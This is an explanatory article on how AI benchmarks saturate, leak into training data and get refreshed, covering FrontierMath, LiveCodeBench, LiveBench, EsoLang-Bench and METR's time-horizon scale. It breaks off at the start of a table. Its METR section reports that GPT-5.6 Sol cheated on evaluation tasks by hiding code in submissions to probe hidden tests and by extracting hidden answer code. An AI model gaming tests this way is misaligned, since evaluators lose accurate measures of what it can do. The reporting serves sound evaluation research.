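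An earlier forecast probably had the same problem. After the release of GPT-5, Epoch AI pooled the runs of many models and found that 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved by at least one of them. It estimated that this share would stay below 70% however many times the same models were rerun, and treated this as a limit on the models' abilities. Since 42% of the problems turned out to contain errors, the limit was probably due in part to the test.

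The old scores are still useful for ranking models that took the old test. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose after the corrections but rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI also ran some earlier models on the corrected problems, and those results show progress more fairly than a trend line that mixes scores from both versions. Epoch AI's capability index instead rescales scores to allow for errors.

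### How Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation

FrontierMath is only one case, and it is among the 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which found that nearly half of them were highly or very highly saturated and found no benefit from private test sets. To build the sample, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 technical reports and similar documents that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They mostly kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and enough published results, then added a few others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age and size, who wrote it and whether its answers were public.

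Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when evaluators can't reliably tell the leading models apart and the best score is close to the highest that models can reach. Nobody knows that maximum for most tests, so they use the best score so far instead. In practice, their index therefore measures only how close together the leading scores are.

The index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best score and the fifth best, divided by the standard error of that gap. It is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its error and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error of that one-point gap is 3.4 points by the index's method, so R is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92.

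That standard error is so large because the method reduces the test to about 22 problems. If it counted all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points, R would be 1.4 and the index would drop to 0.14, in the "low" band. MATH-500 would then look healthy even though its best models fail less than 2% of its problems.

### What went with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues compared benchmarks one property at a time, then fitted a statistical model to all the properties together. Age and test size had the most consistent effects. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose only from 0.51 to 0.60, a trend that was not statistically significant on its own. The link with size is partly built in, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which automatically lowers its index.

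The other comparisons produced few clear differences:

| Property | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the test | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Questions built from templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
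| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | Tests with problems more saturated, but about 21 months older |

Expert authorship is the one design choice the study links to durability. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The paper doesn't give the size of that difference, and it shows the combined model's estimates only in a chart. It also names age as a possible explanation, since the crowdsourced tests were older. Experts may also write harder questions, in which case difficulty would be the cause. Tier 4 had expert authors and still saturated in fourteen months.

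The combined model explains 88% of the variation in the index, but this is weak evidence that it would predict how long a new benchmark will last. The model has nine kinds of predictor for only 60 benchmarks, and one of the predictors, test size, is also used to calculate the index.

### Whether secrecy slows saturation

Akhtar and colleagues say in their conference slides that private test sets have "no protective effect" against saturation. Four private benchmarks are too few to support that conclusion. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a simple count would not have shown a significant benefit, because 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated and four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. It was also unclear which benchmarks were private, since the February 2026 preprint counted eight and the later version counts four.

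The sample may also be unusual because Akhtar and colleagues chose mainly benchmarks that developers report often, which are the ones developers have most reason to train for. A private test that few companies report would rarely have qualified. Evaluators may also choose secrecy for the tests they expect companies to optimise for, and those tests would then saturate quickly for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Because the study did not assign secrecy at random, it can't separate these explanations from the effect of secrecy itself.

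A more basic reason to expect secrecy to have little effect on how long a test lasts is that it only prevents answers from leaking. Scores also rise when models improve or when developers train them on similar questions. If most of the rise comes from real improvement, private and public tests of equal difficulty will saturate at nearly the same speed, though secrecy will still have made the private test's scores more reliable.

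Contamination can make a public test look less saturated on this index. If one of the five leading models has memorised many of the answers and the others have not, its score rises above theirs, which widens the gap between first and fifth place and lowers the index. Hiding the questions would bring the scores closer together, so a private version would appear more saturated while measuring the models more accurately.

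The rise in FrontierMath scores is consistent with models having improved. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4, although Anthropic had no access to the private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did at least as well on the problems OpenAI had never seen as on those it had seen. Training on similar mathematics may have helped all the developers' models, but leaked answers probably didn't cause most of the rise.

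A fairer test of secrecy would split a new benchmark at random, publish one half, hide the other, and track scores on both for several years. If scores rose faster on the public half, the difference would measure how much exposure adds. The hidden questions of NitiBench+ and the held-out tasks of SWE-bench Pro come close to this design, but neither has a long enough record of published scores. Until someone runs such a test, evaluators have good reason to hide questions to keep scores credible, but much weaker reason to expect that hiding them will make a benchmark last longer. Artificial Analysis, for example, has moved 60% of the weight in its model index to private tests.

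Epoch AI has also started a benchmark that does not depend on keeping answers secret. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of research questions that mathematicians have not solved. No model can have memorised a solution before someone finds it.

### The Benchmark Health Index

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how worn out a benchmark is using results from more than the top five models. It scores 158 benchmarks using the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The work had support from SKYEVAL, an evaluation group, and the research arm of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that also develops models.

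The index combines three components, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Discrimination measures how well the test separates models. It combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the distance between the 10th and 90th percentile scores.
- Anti-saturation measures how much room is left for improvement. Most of it (80%) is the average distance from a perfect score, with stronger models counting for more. The other 20% projects the trend in scores 30 days ahead.
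- Impact measures adoption, meaning how many models report the benchmark, again with stronger models counting for more.

Zhu and colleagues judge a model's strength by its results on all the other benchmarks, so that a benchmark's own results don't affect the measure used to grade it. A formula then weights the three components, favoring those that vary widely and overlap little with the others. The weights are 33%, 36% and 32%, so the index is close to a simple average.

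| Benchmark | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Index | Rank of 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (programming) | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 6 |
| ZeroBench (visual puzzles) | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 16 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 126 |
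| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 140 |

Zhu and colleagues compared seven tests widely regarded as saturated, which averaged 0.225, with a group still in use at the frontier, which averaged 0.605. The gap is large, but the comparison is partly circular, because they picked the second group from tests that recent reports still include, and the impact component rewards that inclusion. They describe the comparison as a check of plausibility, not a calibration against a known standard.

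A test can have a high index even if it no longer separates the strongest models. AIME 2025 ranks 16th although its anti-saturation score is only 0.12, because scores are available for many models and weaker models still score well below the leaders. The discrimination component also ignores the number of questions. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The threshold for a real difference can be no more than 2 points, so one lucky answer is enough to count two models as different.

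The two indices agree on Humanity's Last Exam, which Akhtar and colleagues also rate as having low saturation. They disagree on LiveCodeBench, a programming test that regularly adds new problems. Zhu and colleagues rank it sixth for health, but Akhtar and colleagues give it a saturation score of 0.77, in the high band. The versions and dates differ, and so do the models compared. Zhu and colleagues count differences between all pairs of models, weak and strong, whereas Akhtar and colleagues look only at the five best. A test can therefore do well on Zhu and colleagues' measure and still be little help in choosing between the leading models.

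## LiveBench and LiveCodeBench: tests that add new questions on a schedule

To limit contamination, some evaluators rely less on secrecy than on refreshed benchmarks, which add or swap in new questions on a schedule. LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, and LiveBench, which tests language models more broadly, both work this way. Uncheatable Eval applies the same idea by measuring how well models predict newly published text. New questions make a score more credible, but they also change the test, so scores from different months are hard to compare.

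### How LiveCodeBench uses release dates

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three websites that hold regular programming contests. Thousands of people attempt the problems, so unclear wording and wrong answers tend to get noticed. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded each problem's date. The model writes a program for each problem, and the program must pass every test (17 on average) to count as correct. Other parts of the benchmark ask models to repair a faulty program or predict a program's output.

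The dates matter because each model has a training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Evaluators score a model only on problems released after its cutoff, or after the model's release if the developer has not published a cutoff. To compare several models, they use only problems newer than the latest cutoff in the group. Jain and colleagues used the 349 problems released since September 2023 for their main comparison, because DeepSeek had released some of the models that month.

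This rule leaves few problems for testing the newest models. The 511 problems average about 39 a month, so a model with a cutoff three months ago has only about 118 that it can't have seen. A score of 50% on 118 problems has a standard error of 4.6 points, too large to separate most leading models. Evaluators must wait for more contests or accept an imprecise comparison.

In LiveCodeBench's original 2024 results, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest of 52 models. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was only 4.3 points behind GPT-4-Turbo on HumanEval+, an older programming test, but 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench. Developers may have trained their models to do well on the older test, as Jain and colleagues suspected, but its problems were also easier, which would narrow the gap even without such training.

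Some models did much worse on problems released after their training data was collected. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems released since November 2023, its stated cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. If the problems were spread evenly over the 13 months, Codestral's drop is just under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

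The evidence against DeepSeek is much stronger. Its performance dropped on LeetCode problems but not on AtCoder problems, and GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop over the same months. If LeetCode's problems had become harder in September, those models should have done worse too.

Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) describe LiveCodeBench as a widely adopted benchmark that keeps adding problems. Their *Multi-LCB* extends it to other programming languages because the original tests only Python.

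### Whether a drop after the cutoff shows contamination

In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues examined whether a drop in scores after the cutoff is a reliable sign of contamination. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write questions from the theorems in them. Each question has one definite answer and takes more than five steps of reasoning. They removed 47 questions in a manual check, leaving 1,643 spread roughly evenly over the 26 months.

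They then tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta, with training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. The models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.8 points. Contamination would be expected to have the opposite effect, because older papers were more likely to be in the training data. All eight models scored higher on the newer questions in physics, and six did in mathematics. The confidence interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats the 16 results as independent although the models answered the same questions.

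Next, they blanked out important terms in the same papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in. This time scores fell after the cutoff. They found a similar pattern with multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia, but when o4-mini reworded these questions, scores fell less or even rose.

| Questions | Models | Change after the cutoff (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by o4-mini from theorems | Eight models | +2.19 on average |
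| Blanks in abstracts from 400 of the papers | o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | −0.70, −2.30, −1.50 |
| Blanks in abstracts from an earlier set of mathematics papers | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.83, −5.25, −3.54 |
| News events, original wording | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini | −2.65, −1.04, −7.59 |
| News events, reworded by o4-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini | −0.62, +2.81, −4.99 |

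The 400 rewritten programming problems, on which the drop disappeared, came from LiveCodeBench. The changes were light, such as calling an "array" a "list" or replacing round brackets with square ones. Zhang and colleagues could retest only GPT-4o and GPT-4. The DeepSeek model that had shown a steep drop was no longer available.

The researchers tested why wording matters using OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. When the model filled in blanks from a paper's abstract, that paper ranked as the most influential document 77.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% when the model answered questions that a language model had written from the same paper. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a paper can be in the training data and still have little effect on answers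 to a newly worded question.

Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a drop after the cutoff against other methods. They also conclude that a model without a drop may still be contaminated. This conclusion is well supported, because the questions about the 40 OLMo papers were contaminated by design. The LiveCodeBench experiment gives less reason to doubt the drops that Jain and colleagues found. If models had memorised the original wording, rewriting the problems would stop them from recognising old ones, and the drop would disappear.

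Scores can also drop for reasons other than contamination. A model does worse on news from after its cutoff because it has never read about those events, and newer questions may be harder. The best evidence of contamination is therefore a drop at each model's own cutoff while other models' scores on the same questions hold steady, as happened with DeepSeek on LeetCode.

Evaluators who use only questions from after the cutoff avoid this problem, because they don't need to know whether older questions leaked. But the difficulty of the questions can still change over time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores may have risen after the cutoff because recent papers contained more trivial results, which made for easier questions. If so, a model tested on newer papers would look better than an equally capable model tested on older ones.

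### How LiveBench replaces its questions

LiveCodeBench keeps its old problems and lets evaluators filter them by date, whereas LiveBench removes old questions. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 1,000 questions covering 18 tasks in six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Many tasks use recent material. For example, a model may have to correct spelling mistakes inserted into a new scientific abstract, reorder the sentences of a recent film's plot, or summarise a news article from *The Guardian* within a word limit. Other tasks are harder versions of puzzles from earlier benchmarks, and a program can generate them in large numbers.

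Every LiveBench question has an answer that a program can check, so the benchmark does not need a language model as a judge. The overall score is the average of the six category scores, and each category score is the average of its task scores.

White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, so that the whole test would turn over in roughly six months. They mainly replace the oldest tasks and those that are currently easiest for models. They also hold back new questions for a month before publishing them, so about a sixth of the test should be private at any time.

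The schedule protects against contamination only if the questions change faster than they enter new models' training data. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025 with a stated training data cutoff of June 2024. If LiveBench had replaced all its questions every six months, all those in use in April 2025 would have been too new to be in o4-mini's training data. But by late 2024, about five months after LiveBench appeared, White and colleagues had completed only two updates, adding 90 questions in the first and replacing 132 in the second. As a result, 778 of the 1,000 questions still dated from the original release.

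In LiveBench's 2024 results, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest of the 40 models, at 64.7, followed by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 58.5, but Claude scored higher in coding, with 67.1 to o1-preview's 50.8. LiveBench has since grown, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art performance, analyses its results for 58 models on 21 datasets in seven categories. The paper still gives the replacement rate as a sixth of the questions per month.

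### Why models have to take the new questions too

When harder questions replace easier ones, a model's score falls even though the model hasn't changed. White and colleagues found that average scores fell by about 1.2% over the first two updates, among models that had taken every version. If the 1.2% is in percentage points, the fall was larger than ten of the 14 gaps between neighbouring models in their table of the top 15. A model tested after the updates could therefore have ranked several places too low if it had been compared with older models' scores on the original questions.

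The LiveBench paper also reports that the order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions. Much of that agreement was inevitable, because 868 of the 1,000 questions were the same before and after the second update. The correlation also covers models of very different strengths, which are easy to rank consistently, so it is weak evidence of whether close competitors swapped places.

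Replacing a test's questions can put two models in the wrong order on a leaderboard. In an invented example, a test has 600 questions, and its maintainers replace 100 of them each month with harder ones. Model A takes the test in January and solves 420 questions, or 70%. Model B takes it in April, after the maintainers have replaced 300 questions, and solves 408, or 68%. On a leaderboard that lists both scores, A appears to be better by two points, even though B's questions were harder. To compare the models fairly, the maintainers need to run A on the April questions.

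| Model | January test (600 questions) | 300 questions kept from January | 300 new questions | April test (600 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420 (70%) | 210 (70%) | 168 (56%) | 378 (63%) |
| B | not run | 222 (74%) | 186 (62%) | 408 (68%) |

A solves only 63% of the April questions, so B is five points ahead. A's score fell because the new questions are harder, and B was never tested on the easy questions that the maintainers had removed.

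If the maintainers can't rerun A, they can compare the two models on the 300 questions both have answered. B leads by four points, but with 300 questions the standard error of the difference could be as large as 3.7 points. The shared questions are also the oldest. B's developers may have trained it after those questions became public, so part of its lead could come from contamination. The new questions give a fairer comparison if the maintainers wrote them after both models' training cutoffs.

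If a third model, C, took only the January test, the maintainers could use linking to estimate its April score by subtracting the seven points that A lost. The estimate assumes that the new questions are equally hard for every model, and it would be too high if C had memorised the January questions.

LiveBench reruns models on its new questions so that their scores can be compared. White and colleagues planned to test up to 50 models on about 200 questions a month, or 10,000 answers, which they considered well within their budget. To keep that number down, they retain only about two versions of each model family, which drops many of the older models needed to follow progress over several years. Companies also withdraw models, as Zhang and colleagues found with DeepSeek's, after which outsiders may be unable to run them on new questions. Epoch AI notes that each LiveBench release has a fixed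 set of tasks, so scores within one release are comparable.

### EsoLang-Bench's plan to rerun every model

EsoLang-Bench has a written rule for rerunning models, but its maintainers have not yet applied it. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) asked models to solve 80 programming problems in five obscure languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best of the five models tested solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript but no more than nine in any of the obscure languages. Sharma and Chopra expect contamination to be rare because there is little code in these languages online and developers have little commercial reason to train on them, but they accept that this protection will weaken over time.

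They have therefore committed to a refresh every six months, starting on 1 November 2026. For each refresh, they will write at least 40 new private problems and may add another language. They will then use the same harness to rerun every previously reported model on the public and private problems together. They plan to publish each model's overall accuracy and the types of error it made, but not which private problems it solved, so that developers can't use the results to train for particular problems. They will date each set of results and keep it on the leaderboard alongside the earlier ones.

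The first refresh had not taken place by early October 2026, because it was not yet due. If Sharma and Chopra follow the rule, all the models in a given release will have been tested on the same problems, which would prevent the kind of error in the example of models A and B. Readers will still need to avoid comparing two models' scores from different releases. Rerunning the models will also give the companies that host them the text of the private problems, though not the hidden tests.

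Forty new problems may be too few to tell models apart at first. A model that solves 11% of problems would be expected to solve four or five of the 40, and a model half as good would solve two or three. Sharma and Chopra could combine the results from all the languages, but all five models scored zero or close to it in two of the five languages, Whitespace and Unlambda.

### Why a refreshed test can still saturate

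In January 2026, Artificial Analysis removed LiveCodeBench and two other tests from its index of general model ability. VentureBeat reported that the leading models had become too capable for such tests to separate them. LiveCodeBench's regular updates had not prevented this, because its new problems came from contests written for people. People's skills change little from year to year, so the contests stayed at roughly the same difficulty while models improved quickly.

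Jain and colleagues also limited the problems' difficulty. They used only AtCoder's beginner contests, left out the harder problems in them, and took a few problems from Codeforces' lower divisions. This was sensible in 2024, because GPT-4 ranked in the bottom 5% of Codeforces participants and a test that every model fails can't show which is better. These limits also meant that stronger models would eventually solve nearly everything. The maintainers could add problems from advanced contests, but they would then have to rerun the older models.

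LiveBench's maintainers partly address this by replacing the easiest tasks first and aiming for questions that the best models answer correctly 30% to 70% of the time. Its leading models have still scored close together. AIgazine, a small news site, listed a ranking from around the end of 2025 in which Claude Opus 4.5 was first with 76.2 and the next six models were within three points of it. If that version had about 1,000 questions, as in 2024, the standard error of a difference between two models would be up to 1.9 points, so the order of the top seven would be uncertain. The best score was about 11 points higher than o1-preview's in 2024, but that difference doesn't measure progress because the questions had changed.

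## METR's time horizon: one scale kept while its tasks are renewed

The non-profit METR tried to avoid LiveBench's problem with changing questions by using a unit that is not tied to any one test. It reports the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. The scale has covered models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of spring 2026, when METR began to run out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models.

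### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering and AI research, and a program can score each one. METR records how long people with the relevant skills take to finish them. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Models from early 2025 completed almost all of the shortest tasks, and their success rate fell as the tasks got longer.

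METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, as it describes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b is the steepness of the curve. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task time at which p is 80%.

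On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the whole curve. Putting them into the formula gives a steepness of about 0.4, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third.

| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
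|---|---|---|
| 27 min | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 h 12 min | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 2 h 25 min | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 h 49 min | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 h 38 min | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |
| 19 h 16 min | 0.44 to 1 | 31% |

Opus 4.5 completed about half of the five-hour tasks in METR's collection. The horizon refers to the length of the tasks, not the time the model spends working on them.

The curve is also very flat, so small changes in success rate change the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded 55% of the time on five-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the curve equally steep, its horizon would have been about 40% longer.

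### Why hours seemed a durable unit

*Interpreting the METR time horizons post* argues that most benchmarks are of little use for forecasting because nobody has yet built the tests that will be hard enough for the models of 2027. METR's method avoids this problem by using the time people need for each task, instead of models that took both tests, to make scores on different tests comparable. If a skilled person needs two hours for an old task and two hours for a new one, both have the same place on the scale, and METR can replace one with the other without running every old model again.

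Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon also has no maximum. One Useful Thing, a newsletter by the business professor Ethan Mollick, counts eight doublings from GPT-4, at about four minutes, to the best model of April 2026, at 17 hours. A single test scored in percentages could not cover that range.

### The new suite of January 2026

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons from 170 to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different evaluation software, which had a relatively small effect on the results.

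Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320. Other models' horizons changed more:

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Enlarged suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

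The new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error, but they are lower for the two oldest models and higher for the newer ones, which makes progress look faster. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the later GPT-4 on the original suite and 59 times as long on the enlarged one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. Two tasks that each take a person two hours can differ greatly in difficulty for GPT-4, so horizons still depend on which tasks are in the suite.

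METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to their harness, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR's long-run trend therefore combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models.

The larger suite made the estimates more precise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 1 h 50 min to 21 h on the old suite and 2 h 50 min to 12 h on the larger one.

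In March, METR corrected an error in its statistical model. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction. If the full 20% applied to that model, its horizon would be about 256 minutes, below its value on the original suite, and the correction would have changed its horizon more than the new tasks did.

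### Whose hours the scale measures

The scale also depends on the people METR times. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The effect of such a bias depends on whether it is the same for short and long tasks. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the order of the models and the rate of progress would be correct.

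An error that affects only long tasks would be more serious, and METR has much less evidence about those. It timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the rest. If those estimates were twice the true length, the newest models' horizons would be inflated but GPT-4's would not, so progress would look faster than it was. In January METR revised the human times of 26 existing tasks.

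An hour on METR's tasks would not be equivalent to an hour of work elsewhere, even if the times were accurate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested months earlier, had a horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks.

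Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* treats gaps like this as evidence that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in practice. Part of the difference comes from how the two organisations estimate human time. METR used generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish some of the same tasks up to ten times faster. Real research tasks are also less clearly defined than METR's, and their success rates vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. The gap is good evidence against applying METR's horizons directly to work inside a laboratory, but it does not show that METR ranked the models wrongly.

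### The limit at about 16 hours

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it, including many that the model fails. The 31 long tasks soon proved too few. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

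Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what the task suite could measure. METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so one more success among those five raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, a 20-point difference, from 50% to 70%, corresponds to about a fourfold difference in task length. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable for this reason.

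The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview had exhausted the tasks only at the 50% success rate and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He was right about the 80% horizon, which Naam puts at four hours for Mythos Preview, well within the suite's range. But METR's horizons have been doubling about every four months, and at that pace the 80% horizon would reach 16 hours in about eight months.

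Measuring 95% reliability is harder because a few flawed tasks can keep even a perfect model below that level. In January METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or models could easily game them. Errors in the remaining tasks would have little effect on a 50% horizon but could make a 95% horizon meaningless.

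METR's unit, hours of human work, stays the same as models improve, but METR needs longer tasks to keep measuring them. It can measure a 100-hour horizon only with tasks of about that length. Timing one person on a 16-hour task takes two working days, and timing one person on a 100-hour task takes two and a half weeks. If horizons double every four months, the human time needed to calibrate one task at the frontier grows eightfold in a year. METR can estimate the times instead, as it did for most of its long tasks, but then the scale depends less on measured human work.

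### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the horizon even harder to estimate. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

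METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The longest estimate is 24 times the shortest, which equals about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

As a simplified example of why the treatment of cheating can matter so much, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators leave those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, the difference between 40% and 70% changes the horizon by a factor of more than eight.

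The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considers none of these values a reliable measure of the model's abilities. Counting cheating as failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. If the model cheats more often on tasks it can't solve, leaving the attempts out makes the remaining tasks easier than the full set. All three calculations also treat undetected cheating as success. METR adds that the prompts in its harness can affect how often a model cheats. The two longer estimates also lie far above 16 hours, where the suite has only five tasks.

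The ranking also changes with the method. GPT-5.6 Sol is behind Mythos Preview if its time horizon is estimated at 11.3 hours, but far ahead if the estimate is 71 or 270 hours. METR concluded from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far above the existing state of the art.

### METR's new tasks since the summer

METR has also tried a scale that uses money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the better value. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300.

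Because the contest has no pass mark, a stronger model can keep improving on the record, and METR does not need a longer task each time models get better. However, the result covers only one kind of work, and the human cost is very uncertain. In September, METR (2026) used a restricted version of the contest as one of five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. In another task, the model had to assess conceptual arguments.

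In METR's broader update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concluded that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

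The longer tasks extend the range of the scale, and the open-ended ones test work that the original suite largely left out. Like the January additions, they also change what a horizon measures. If models do better on coding than on judgement, adding judgement tasks that take humans just as long will shorten their horizons even though the models are no worse. As with LiveBench, a fair comparison of two models therefore requires running both on the same tasks.

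## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: a weighted average whose tests are replaced

A single organisation can test every model on the same tasks. Artificial Analysis does this for its Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on several tests into one score out of 100. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes it as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. The firm regularly replaces the tests to keep the index useful for comparing the latest models. It released nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, counting small patches.

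### How version 5 combines nine tests

Version 5 appeared on 27 October 2026. Artificial Analysis sorts its nine tests into four categories, each worth 25% of the total:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Access |
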